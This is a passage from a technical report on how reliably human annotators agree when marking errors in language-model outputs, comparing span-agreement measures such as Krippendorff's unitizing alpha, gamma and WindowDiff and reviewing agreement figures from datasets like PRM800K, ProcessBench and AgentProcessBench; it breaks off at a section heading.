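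In the Danube answer, Ana's two-token span has 19 possible positions and Ben's six-token span has 15. Across all 285 combinations, the spans share an average of 0.62 tokens, so the expected F1 is 0.16. The general formula for chance correction then adjusts the observed F1 of 0.50 to (0.50 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.41. In a 200-token answer, the expected F1 would be only 0.015. The usual justification therefore holds for long documents but not for answers of a sentence or two.

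### Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing

Krippendorff's extension of alpha to unitizing, described in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014), divides each annotator's copy of the text into marked spans, called units, and the gaps between them. When two copies are aligned, their units and gaps intersect in three ways: unit with unit, unit with gap, and gap with gap. The extension uses the lengths of these intersections where ordinary alpha uses pairs of labels.

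The basic coefficient, $_u\alpha$, treats "gap" as one more category. For plain categories it is

$$_u\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o=\frac{\sum_{c\neq k}\ell_{ck}}{\ell}, \qquad D_e=\frac{\sum_{c\neq k}\ell_c\,\ell_k}{\ell^2-\sum_{\text{units}}L^2-\sum_{\text{gaps}}L}$$

With two annotators, $\ell_{ck}$ is the length of text that one assigns to category $c$ and the other to category $k$, counted once from each annotator's side. $\ell_c$ is the total length of category $c$ across both annotators' copies of the text, and $\ell$ is the combined length of the two copies. $L$ is the length of a single unit or gap.

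Ana's and Ben's copies have 40 tokens between them, so $\ell$ is 40. Ana and Ben disagree on four tokens, each counted twice, so $D_o$ is 8/40, or 0.20. The expected disagreement is based on drawing two tokens at random from the 40, which gives 40², or 1,600, ordered pairs. Krippendorff removes the 2² + 6² = 40 pairs that match a unit with itself, since one annotator's single decision cannot be evidence of agreement. Gaps are not decisions of the same kind, so he removes only the pairing of each gap token with itself, which is 32 more pairs. Of the remaining 1,528 pairs, 2 × 8 × 32 = 512 combine a marked token with an unmarked one. $D_e$ is therefore 512/1,528, or 0.335, and $_u\alpha$ is 1 − 0.20/0.335, or about 0.40.

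Ordinary alpha with tokens as items would be 0.39. This is close to $_u\alpha$ because $_u\alpha$ treats a span as a whole only when calculating the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement depends on lengths alone, and Krippendorff acknowledges that this ignores where one unit stops and the next begins. If Ben marked tokens 4–9 as one error and Ana marked 4–6 and 7–9 as two separate errors, $_u\alpha$ would be 1.

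Disagreement about the type of error also affects $_u\alpha$. If Ana had labeled her span false and Ben had labeled his irrelevant, their two shared tokens would also count as disagreement, and $_u\alpha$ would drop to 0.14. $_{\mid u}\alpha$ would stay at 0.40 because it measures only agreement on which text is marked. $_{cu}\alpha$ measures only agreement on type, in the places where both annotators marked something. In the original example, Ana and Ben used a single type, so they could not disagree about type and $_{cu}\alpha$ is undefined.

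Unlike the lowercase $_u\alpha$, Krippendorff's $_U\alpha$ leaves out text that both annotators left unmarked, and it compares whole units. The difference between two overlapping units is the length that only one of them covers, plus the length of their overlap if their types differ. For a unit that falls entirely inside the other annotator's gap, the difference is twice the unit's length. The observed disagreement is the average of these differences.

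Ana and Ben have one pair of spans, with a difference of 4. The expected difference is the average over eight positions of the two-token span as it slides along the six-token one. The shorter span lies wholly inside the longer one in five positions (difference 4), has one token outside it in two (difference 6), and only touches it in one (difference 8). The average is 40/8, or 5, so $_U\alpha$ is 1 − 4/5, or 0.20. This is half of $_u\alpha$ because the 14 tokens that neither annotator marked no longer contribute, and because the expected difference includes only positions where the spans overlap or touch.

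In Krippendorff's own example, two observers identify nine units, in numbered categories, on a text of length 76. In this case, $_U\alpha$ is instead the higher figure.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Ana and Ben | Krippendorff's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $_u\alpha$ | Match of units and gaps, including types | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| $_{\mid u}\alpha$ | Match of marked and unmarked text only | 0.40 | 0.34 |
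| $_{cu}\alpha$ | Types, where both marked something | undefined | 0.46 |
| $_U\alpha$ | Match of the units themselves, including types | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Readers therefore can't tell which coefficient a paper means if it reports only "unitized alpha". A later coefficient covers each single category. *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016), the manual for software that computes the whole family, states that an annotator's own units must not overlap. The program will not load data that breaks this rule, so a project that lets annotators mark a false phrase inside an irrelevant passage has to analyse each error type separately. The software also computes bootstrap confidence intervals. For the example supplied with it, which again has two coders and a length of 76, the 95% interval for $_u\alpha$ runs from 0.25 to 0.53.

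### Gamma

Mathet and colleagues instead treat each span as a single claim that something is present, so measuring agreement requires working out which of Ana's spans corresponds to which of Ben's. Their coefficient, gamma (γ), finds this correspondence and the level of agreement together.

The calculation begins with the dissimilarity of two spans. For position, Mathet and colleagues use

$$d_{\text{pos}}(u,v)=\left(\frac{|s_u-s_v|+|e_u-e_v|}{(e_u-s_u)+(e_v-s_v)}\right)^2$$

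where $s$ and $e$ are the boundaries at which a span starts and ends. Ana's span runs from the boundary after token 5 to the one after token 7, and Ben's from 3 to 9. Each boundary is off by 2 and the lengths add up to 8, so the dissimilarity is (4/8)², or 0.25. A difference in type adds between 0 and 1, and researchers can set smaller values for types that are easily confused.

The next step is to pair the spans. Each pair adds its dissimilarity to a total, and each span left without a partner adds 1, so pairing two spans lowers the total only if their dissimilarity is below 2. The disorder of an alignment is this total divided by the average number of spans per annotator. Pairing Ana's span with Ben's gives a disorder of 0.25, while leaving both unpaired gives 2, so the best alignment pairs them. It would still pair them if Ana and Ben disagreed completely about the type, which would raise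 the disorder to 1.25. With many spans, the program searches for the alignment with the lowest disorder, and the partner of one span can depend on spans elsewhere in the text.

Finally, gamma compares the disorder $\delta$ of the best alignment with the average disorder $\delta_e$ of random annotations:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\delta}{\delta_e}$$

There is no simple formula for $\delta_e$, so the program generates random annotations and aligns each set as it aligned the real ones. Mathet and colleagues prefer to combine annotations from different texts in the same project, which can match only by chance. When only one text is available, the program cuts an annotator's copy at a random point and swaps the two parts. For the Danube answer, if the two spans keep their lengths and are equally likely to fall anywhere, the average disorder $\delta_e$ is 1.27. Gamma is then 1 − 0.25/1.27, or about 0.80,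 twice the value of $_u\alpha$.

Gamma is this high because it treats a small span inside a larger one as a near miss. It can also give partial credit to spans that share no text. If Ana marked tokens 6–7 and Ben marked 8–9, every overlap measure would be at or below zero, but the dissimilarity would be 1 and gamma about 0.39. Mathet and colleagues defend this with the example of "Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)", where one annotator might mark the name and another the abbreviation. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn whether two people noticed the same thing, but a developer who wants to reward tokens would get contradictory labels from Ana and Ben on all four.

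Splitting an error differently can lower gamma without lowering $_u\alpha$. If Ana marks tokens 4–6 and 7–9 as separate spans and Ben marks 4–9 as one, one of Ana's spans has no partner and gamma's disorder is 0.74, but $_u\alpha$ is a perfect 1. Gamma also gives a missed ten-token span the same weight as a missed one-token span, while under $_u\alpha$ the longer omission adds ten times as much observed disagreement.

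Aligning spans also helps separate disagreements about type from disagreements about position. Suppose both annotators mark a false phrase followed by an irrelevant one, but Ana places the border between them one token earlier. $_{cu}\alpha$ counts that token as a disagreement about type. Mathet, in *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization*, offers a version of gamma that compares the types of aligned spans and so counts no disagreement here. A related version measures this agreement separately for each error type, which could reveal that annotators confuse "irrelevant" with "repetitive", for example.

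Mathet and colleagues tested gamma on artificial annotations that they damaged by moving, splitting, adding or deleting spans and by changing their categories. Gamma fell steadily as the damage increased, while $_u\alpha$ did not change in response to splits and was sometimes negative. They say they designed the test for tasks in which short spans matter as much as long ones. The $_u\alpha$ they tested was an earlier version, based on squared lengths, that Krippendorff has since withdrawn. The test shows that gamma behaves as its designers intended, but it is weak evidence against the current alphas, except that they too are insensitive to splits.

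The result can depend heavily on the settings. For example, *opt-gamma*, a later program for two annotators, measures the distance between two spans' positions as 1 minus their intersection over union, and by default pairs them only if that distance is at most 0.5. Ana's and Ben's spans are 0.67 apart, so they would go unmatched.

Gamma's most serious limitation for error labels is that it can't be calculated when neither annotator marks anything, because the average number of spans is then zero and the disorder is undefined. Kasner and colleagues, who used the *pygamma-agreement* implementation described by Titeux (2021), treat gamma as undefined when even one annotator marks nothing, and they skip those texts. This excludes cases where one annotator found an error and the other found none, which are among the worst disagreements a project can have. The average gamma over the remaining texts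 therefore overstates agreement.

Kasner and colleagues therefore report a separate score for the skipped texts. The score is 1 if neither annotator marked anything. If only one did, it is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of spans that annotator marked, so it is 0.5 if Ben marked one span and Ana none. The score is not corrected for chance, so it will be high whenever most answers are correct, even if the annotators never find the same error.

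### Boundary measures

Some measures compare only the places where a text is divided. To compute WindowDiff, a researcher slides a fixed-size window along the text and counts each annotator's boundaries inside it. The score is the share of windows in which the counts differ, so 0 is perfect. Ana's boundaries come after tokens 5 and 7, and Ben's after 3 and 9. With a window that covers three possible boundary positions, the counts differ in 7 of 17 windows, a score of 0.41. Two of the matching windows contain one boundary from each annotator, in different places.

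Boundary edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one set of boundaries into the other. If the researcher counts a two-token shift as a near miss, turning Ana's boundaries into Ben's takes two shifts. Otherwise it takes two deletions and two insertions. James reports that researchers often consider this distance more robust than WindowDiff or gamma for comparing how annotators divide up conversations.

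Mathet and colleagues point out that WindowDiff does not correct for chance and assumes that the segments cover the whole text and are all of one kind. Scattered errors do not cover the whole text, and a boundary score does not distinguish the inside of an error from the outside. Boundary measures are better suited to checking whether people divide a solution into steps at the same places.

### Choosing a measure

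Text that neither annotator marks raises some measures but not others. If 180 correct tokens followed the Danube answer and neither annotator marked any of them, token kappa and $_u\alpha$ would both rise to 0.49 and gamma to 0.87, while token F1 would stay at 0.50 and $_U\alpha$ at 0.20. A reward model trains on unmarked text too, so it is worth reporting one measure that includes it and one that does not. *BAIT* (2026), a dataset of passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, does something similar by reporting kappa for whether an article contains a trigger and token F1 for where the trigger is.

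James notes that no span or boundary measure has an accepted scale for what counts as good agreement. The thresholds researchers use for kappa and alpha do not transfer to these measures, and the same two marks can have a gamma of 0.80 and a token F1 of 0.50. Comparisons are safe only between figures that use the same measure, unit and matching rule.

In the table, each measure is calculated on a single answer. Pooling the answers before calculating F1, kappa or the alphas removes most of the undefined cases. However, an answer that both annotators left unmarked has no effect on pooled F1.

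| Measure | Ana and Ben | Question | Boundaries slightly off | Nothing marked | Long spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | Did both mark identical spans? | No credit | 0 if one marks nothing; undefined if neither marks anything | Same weight as short ones |
| Intersection over union | 0.33 | How much of the text marked by either did both mark? | Credit for the overlap | As above | Weight grows with length |
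| Token F1 | 0.50 | If one marked a token, how often did the other? | Credit for the overlap | As above | Weight grows with length |
| Token kappa | 0.41 | How far do they agree on each token, beyond chance? | Credit for the overlap | As above | Weight grows with length |
| Sentence agreement | 1 | Did both flag the same sentences? | No effect unless a span enters another sentence | Works normally | May flag several sentences |
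| $_u\alpha$ | 0.40 | How well do units and gaps coincide, beyond chance? | Credit for the overlap | 0 or below if one marks nothing; undefined if neither marks anything | Weight grows with length |
| $_U\alpha$ | 0.20 | How well do the units coincide, leaving out shared gaps? | Credit for the overlap | Undefined with fewer than two spans in all | Weight grows with length |
| Gamma | 0.80 | How well do the spans pair up? | Small penalty, with some credit even without overlap | Undefined if either marks nothing | Same weight; shifts count relative to length |
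| WindowDiff | 0.41 (0 is best) | Are there equally many boundaries in each window? | Reduced penalty | Works; 0 if neither marks anything | Only the ends count |
| Boundary edit distance | 2 shifts | How many changes make the boundaries identical? | Reduced penalty | Works; 0 if neither marks anything | Only the ends count |

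## How far people agree on which step is wrong

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K in 2023, and later researchers have trained process reward models on its labels and built test sets from them. The full release holds 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions to competition mathematics problems. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain after excluding quality-control items and tasks that annotators could not complete.

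Annotators had to label 30 test solutions before joining the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels. The researchers had already marked the steps that an annotator could reasonably call incorrect, and they admitted only people who matched those marks at least 75% of the time. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds of collection, removed annotators whose results fell too far, and used common mistakes to teach the rest.

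These checks measure how often annotators match the researchers' labels, not how often they agree with each other. Two people who each match the researchers on 75% of a test may agree with each other on as little as 50% of it, if they never make mistakes on the same question, or on all of it, if they make the same mistakes. A thirty-question test is also short enough that someone whose true match rate is 65% has about a one in eight chance of passing, if each question counts once.

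Lightman and colleagues report no coefficient for agreement between annotators in their account of the data collection. It may be possible to calculate one, because the full release includes the quality-control labels and several annotators probably judged the same test solutions. But the researchers had been able to identify the errors in those solutions themselves, so agreement on them could well be higher than on the rest. Most of the other solutions reached a wrong answer but were still rated highly by the reward model in use at the time, so their mistakes may have been hard for people to find too.

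### Experts on competition mathematics

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected several judgments of each solution. Their annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training, passed an examination and completed a tutorial. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which made them slower and their labels worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solution and answer to each problem, but told them to still check the model's solution step by step.

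Three experts first named the earliest wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none. If they disagreed, a fourth expert judged the solution, and then a fifth if necessary, until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of all solutions.

The table shows how many experts it took to reach agreement on the retained solutions. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from three sets of competition problems.

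| Subset | Final label | Solutions | First three agreed | Needed a fourth | Needed a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | no error | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| MATH | no error | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| MATH | error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | no error | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
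| Omni-MATH | no error | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Omni-MATH | error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

Weighted by the number of solutions, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of what remains in the dataset. They cannot have agreed on the discarded solutions, apart from a handful that Zheng and colleagues removed for another reason. Across everything the experts judged, the first three therefore agreed on roughly

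$$0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.46$$

or 46% of solutions.

The same figures also give a range for how often two experts agreed, which is a less demanding standard than three-way agreement. If the first three experts were unanimous, all three pairs agree. If they split two to one, one pair agrees, and if all three differ, none does. When a fourth expert settled a solution, the first three must have split two to one. When a solution needed a fifth expert or was discarded, the first three may have split two to one or all differed. Averaged over all solutions, two experts picked at random from the first three therefore had a 50% to 64% chance of giving the same answer.

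Agreement was much lower on solutions with an error. The first three experts agreed on 88% of the solutions finally labelled error-free and on 54% of the others. Part of this gap arises because there is only one way to label a solution error-free, but an error in an eight-step solution can be placed at any of eight steps. The table does not separate disagreements about whether there was an error from disagreements only about where it was. Many labels in the harder subsets were contested. For over a quarter of the erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, two of the five experts disagreed with the final label.

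Uesato and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They too asked annotators for the first mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems and gave them a reference solution, but they counted only major mistakes. For the GSM8K solutions that ProcessBench kept, the method used above puts agreement between two experts at 85% to 87%, and including the discarded solutions would lower this. Both projects removed data in ways that raise agreement, so their figures are not directly comparable. Uesato and colleagues removed the labels of annotators who often disagreed with the others, while Zheng and colleagues removed the most disputed solutions.

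Zheng and colleagues also dropped solutions that the experts had judged correct even though the final answer did not match the reference. These were rare (less than 1%) and mostly on Olympiad-level problems. Unless the reference answer was wrong, all three mathematicians had missed an error in each case. Checking the final answer can reveal a shared mistake of this kind, but not one where all three blame the same wrong step.

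Labeling steps takes much more work on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains labels for 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent Olympiad-level problems. The annotators, most of whom had advanced graduate training, worked with the official solutions, and reviewers then checked the labels in three rounds. Labeling and review took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Such review can remove mistakes, but it does not measure reliability, because a reviewer who starts from an existing label is not judging independently. If the trend in ProcessBench continues on harder problems, agreement between independent annotators on these steps would be low.

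### Simple puzzles, science and logic

People can agree almost perfectly when the task is mechanical. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had at least three annotators with no special expertise find the first error in each of 1,200 solutions by the language model PaLM 2. The tasks were sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, simple logical deduction and multistep arithmetic. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.979 and 0.998 on all four tasks.

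Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are likely to be unambiguous. In one solution, a step that should put four words in order lists only three. Anyone who counts the words will find the error, without having to judge whether the step is sufficiently justified. These results show that the first-error format does not itself cause disagreement and that people without expertise can use it reliably, but the results are a poor guide to how people would judge a proof.

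*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied first-error labelling to four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators judged each solution and explained any error they found. All had bachelor's degrees, in the relevant subject for the science problems. If they disagreed, each saw the others' answers and explanations and could accept or dispute them. In a second round, they read the counterarguments and could change their answers again. Sun and colleagues kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed. They discarded about 15% of solutions, including some whose label conflicted with the final answer.

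Of the 3,595 solutions that Sun and colleagues kept, the share on which annotators agreed unanimously ranged from 72% for problems that mix several kinds of logic to 92% for inductive reasoning. Among the sciences, it was highest in physics (87%) and lowest in biology (76%). The overall figure they give, 76.4%, does not match their breakdown by subject, which averages about 81%. As in ProcessBench, annotators disagreed more often on solutions with errors. In physics, for example, they were unanimous on 93% of the solutions without an error and 80% of those with one.

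Sun and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the two rounds of discussion worked, which suggests they measured agreement after those discussions. If so, the figures are not comparable with ProcessBench's 66%, which comes from first judgments. An annotator may change an answer because a colleague has pointed out a real error, or because they are tired of arguing by the second round, and the final labels don't show which happened. To measure reliability, a project has to keep and compare the annotators' original answers.

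In *ProJudge*, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had six experts judge solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some of which involve diagrams. The dataset has 50,118 step labels, including those on 400 reference solutions in which the researchers simply marked every step as right. To measure agreement, they had annotators label a random subset again, and they sent solutions with large discrepancies back for new labels. Their description of the quality control does not report the level of agreement, so readers cannot use the second labels to judge the rest of the dataset.

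### The actions of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its steps include actions as well as statements, and many are exploratory. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories. Annotators marked each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if neutral or exploratory, and −1 if wrong or harmful. After an error, they also had to give −1 to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

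Two experts, each with at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, labelled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, which implies that chance would have produced about 53% agreement. Fan and colleagues present these figures as agreement between the independent labels, before the experts settled their differences by discussion.

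The rule about dependent steps removes some ambiguity, but it also lets one judgment decide many labels, as happens when researchers turn a first-error label into step labels. The labels for the 8,509 steps therefore reflect fewer than 8,509 independent judgments.

In *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026), two annotators each read the same 200 coding-agent trajectories and judged whether each of eleven recurring process defects was present. Raw agreement was 83% and kappa was 0.65 before a third reviewer settled the differences. This kappa is not directly comparable with Fan and colleagues' 0.767, because the annotators judged whole trajectories and did not have to locate the defects.

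Agreement varied with the type of defect. Kappa was 0.77 for needlessly repeated steps and 0.75 for overlong chains of actions, but 0.52 for "wrapper workflows", which pass work along without adding anything, and 0.47 for "weak tools", which are available but hard for the model to discover and use. An annotator can spot a repeated command by comparing two lines of the log, but to identify a weak tool, they have to judge what the agent should have used instead.

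The kappas for the rarer defects look too high, however. He et al. report 74% raw agreement on weak tools, and their automatic detector flagged this defect in 17% of cases. If the annotators used the label about as often, kappa should be roughly 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how one counts the few cases they marked as exempt. For kappa to reach 0.47, they must have used it much more often. Even so, agreement still differs between the defects. Raw agreement was also lowest on weak tools, compared with 89% on repeated steps, although rare labels usually raise it.

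### Agreement with a model is a different measurement

Many step labels now come from language models. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* notes that researchers often use such labels in law and medicine, where human experts cost more than they do in mathematics. People may then check a sample of the labels, and how often they agree with the model is easy to mistake for a measure of how reliable human labels are.

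In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) used the language model QwQ-32B to label 109,664 steps taken by a model that answers questions using a search engine. The researchers then labelled the steps in 50 of the trajectories themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them. QwQ-32B called 64% of all the steps good. If the researchers and QwQ-32B both used "good" at that rate in the sample, chance agreement would be 54% and Scott's pi about 0.65. These figures describe how closely QwQ-32B's labels follow the researchers' judgment, but not whether two of the researchers would have agreed with each other.

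In a second audit, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabelled 500 steps under the same instructions. It agreed with QwQ-32B on 80.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.61. The average hides large differences between kinds of step:

| Kind of step | Steps audited | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

Kim and colleagues give little weight to the last row because reasoning steps make up only 10% of the audit. This is reasonable for their system, since such steps make up only 0.5% of the training data. These steps were judged on whether they contributed useful information, so the result does not carry over directly to mathematics, where annotators mainly judge correctness. But the overall kappa of 0.61 would mislead anyone planning to use the same method on text that is mostly reasoning.

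Two models can agree because they were trained on similar text and make the same mistakes, so high agreement between models is weak evidence that people would accept the labels. Low agreement does not prove that people would disagree.

In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers inspected 450 automatic labels on reasoning about software tests and changed 46 of them. They left 89.8% unchanged, which is close to the 89.1% agreement in AgentProcessBench. The two figures support different conclusions, though, because someone checking an existing label may let a doubtful one stand without making the decision that an unlabelled step would require.

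### What shared aids do to agreement

In most of these projects, annotators had aids beyond the problem and the model's solution. Measuring agreement with those aids makes sense if every annotator will have the same ones when labelling the training data. But the resulting figure describes the whole procedure, and does not show that the annotators would have reached the same verdicts without them.

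Annotators who know the correct final answer can tell that a solution contains an error if it ends in a different one. In ProcessBench, half of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, so for these, annotators with the reference answer only had to agree on where the error was. In the main phase of PRM800K, annotators also knew the correct answer, and about 87% of solutions ended in a wrong one. Agreement would probably be lower if people had to judge the same steps without knowing the correct answer, as a reward model often has to.

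A reference solution gives annotators knowledge they may lack, so it should make their labels more accurate as well as more consistent. But it can also lead them to make the same mistake. In the pencil problem from the beginning of this report, the obvious solution subtracts the 20 pencils the school gives away and then divides by 2. A model might instead divide the original 84 pencils first, write that each class's share is 42, and subtract 10 from each share later. This method is sound, but two annotators who compare it with the reference line by line might both call the second step wrong. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid favouring one path to the answer.

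Suggested labels are riskier, because annotators see an answer to the question they are supposed to judge. In pilot studies for AgentProcessBench, complicated tasks made annotators less consistent. Fan and colleagues then gave them official solutions and three language models' labels for each step, and told them to check every step themselves. The final human labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that the experts kept their independence.

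The low match does rule out wholesale copying. It does not rule out an effect on the steps where annotators were unsure, and these matter most for agreement. Suppose two annotators are unsure about the same fifth of the steps and, without help, would toss a coin between two labels. They would agree on half of those steps. Now suppose both see the same suggestion, and each adopts it 70% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Each gives the suggested label with a probability of 0.85, so they agree on

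$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.75$$

or about 75% of the unsure steps. This raises their agreement on all steps by about 5 percentage points, although neither of them has become any better at judging.

If the effect were that large, Fan and colleagues' annotators would have agreed on about 84% of steps without the suggestions, and kappa would have been about 0.66 instead of 0.77. The effect would raise the annotators' match with the suggestions by only 7 points, so a match of around 70% is compatible with it. The real effect could be smaller, since the three models did not always suggest the same label. A project could measure it by withholding the suggestions on a random subset of trajectories and comparing agreement with and without them.

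## How far people agree on which words are wrong

Wu and colleagues collected marked spans to train rewards on, and they measured agreement before deciding how much text each reward should cover. T5-large, a small language model, wrote the text by answering factual questions using Wikipedia passages. The researchers chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a five-question qualification task. Two different workers then marked the errors in each of 300 answers.

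The workers seldom chose exactly the same boundaries. They agreed much more often on whether a larger unit contained an error, so Wu and colleagues assigned rewards to those units: the sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) for irrelevance and similar faults, the sentence for facts, and the whole answer for completeness. The first two columns of figures below come from their paper. The last is a rough correction for chance agreement, which assumes that errors were as common in the 300 answers as in the rest of the data.

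| Question | Unit | Raw agreement | Units with an error | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| False or unverifiable? | sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Information missing? | whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

Completeness has higher raw agreement than irrelevance but a lower pi, because most answers were incomplete. The pi of 0.82 for facts is probably too high. The 32% used to calculate it leaves out sentences marked only as irrelevant, which workers did not have to check for factual errors. If those made up half of all sentences and the 92% raw agreement includes them, pi would be about 0.70.

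That rule also means that one disagreement can look like two. Suppose Ana marks a clause as irrelevant and moves on, while Ben considers it relevant, checks it and finds it false. Their labels then appear to disagree about the facts as well as relevance, although Ana never judged the facts.

Before training, Wu and colleagues dropped irrelevance marks shorter than five words, having noticed that most of these covered very little information or came from especially strict workers. But the instructions told workers to make each mark as short as possible, so the filter was more likely to delete the marks of people who followed the instructions closely. It also meant that when workers disagreed about whether a short phrase was irrelevant, the more lenient judgement stood. Wu and colleagues did not apply the filter to factual errors, where a single wrong name or date can matter.

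The workers could also see a human-written answer, which the instructions used to define which background information was relevant. Agreement on relevance would probably be lower without it. Even so, Wu and colleagues found more agreement on each type of error than on which of two whole answers was better, and they attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the errors.

### False statements in model output

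Researchers often call a false or unsupported statement by a language model a hallucination. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, asked annotators to mark the smallest span that would have to change to make the text consistent with its source. The model, Llama 2 13B, summarised news articles, replied in conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three people annotated each output. Their agreement on whether an output contained any hallucination, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.39 for the summaries, 0.50 for the conversations and 0.55 for the restaurant descriptions.

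CH-Wang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that annotators had generally noticed the same false item but marked different words. For example, where a description wrongly called a restaurant "high rated", one annotator marked both words and another marked only "high". Annotators had been told to mark the minimum, but the instruction left room for disagreement about which words that included.

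CH-Wang and colleagues also had a separate expert annotate the test outputs, as a human benchmark for their automatic hallucination detectors. The expert had studied the earlier annotations and practised with feedback. The researchers compared the expert's marks with a merged version of the original three annotators' marks, in which a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of the three had marked it. Their span F1 gives partial credit for overlap, counts a span that only one side marked as a miss, and ignores outputs that neither side marked.

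They also scored a random guesser after tuning its flagging rate to maximize F1. The "gain" columns below rescale the expert's score so that 0 is the guesser's score and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Any hallucination: expert F1 | Guesser | Gain | Span: expert F1 | Guesser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
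| Restaurants | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The span F1 of 0.84 for conversations is only 0.09 above what a guesser could reach. Annotators had to mark a whole reply if it was only an opinion and used none of the supplied fact, so many of the marks were probably long and easy to match by chance. In the restaurant descriptions, a guesser almost never found the right words, so an F1 of 0.56 is a better result than it appears. For the summaries, the expert did only slightly better than guessing on either question. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that checking a summary means reading a long article.

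Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, measured the presence, type and position of errors separately. Their dataset contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages. Three annotators marked the errors in each answer, using as few characters as possible, and labelled each span as one of five types, such as an invented object or a wrong count. Some answers were sampled at random from five models. Gemma 3, one of the five, selected other model outputs in an attempt to balance the types of error. People wrote the rest, each with a deliberate mistake.

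| Source of the answers | Presence (alpha) | Pairs agreeing on presence | Type, where all three found an error (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 | 71% | 0.43 |
| Outputs picked by a model | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 79% | 0.63 |

Mickus and colleagues used a version of alpha that fixes chance agreement on presence at 50%, so the second column of figures follows from the first. This is a drawback here because two people who flagged almost everything would score well on the human-written answers, nearly all of which were meant to contain an error. If annotators flagged 80% of the human-written answers and 35% of the random ones, ordinary alpha would be about 0.33 and 0.35 respectively, and the human-written answers would no longer score higher.

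Agreement on type is better evidence that the human-written mistakes were clearer, because Mickus and colleagues measured it with ordinary alpha. Still, they compared only the first span each annotator marked, and there is less doubt about which span that will be when an answer was written to contain exactly one mistake. One of their tables has two column headings in the wrong order, so the figures here follow their other tables.

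For outputs picked by a model, the reported intersection over union between the positions annotators marked averaged 0.42, or 0.31 if the error types also had to match. The definition leaves open what score two annotators receive when neither marks anything. If that score is 1, some of the 0.42 reflects agreement that there was no error.

Annotators can agree on what kind of error an answer contains but disagree about which words are wrong. In one answer from the dataset, a model wrote in French that a black sheep was grazing, with its head lowered towards the grass. All three annotators found a hallucination and called it an invention. One marked four short phrases, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the entire answer. Their average intersection over union was about 0.6.

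The material affected agreement as much as the sampling method did. On model outputs, alpha for presence ranged from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3, and from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese. Each language had its own group of 11 or 12 annotators, so differences between annotators may explain some of the gap between languages. A project should therefore measure agreement again when it switches to another model's output.

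### Outsiders and experts

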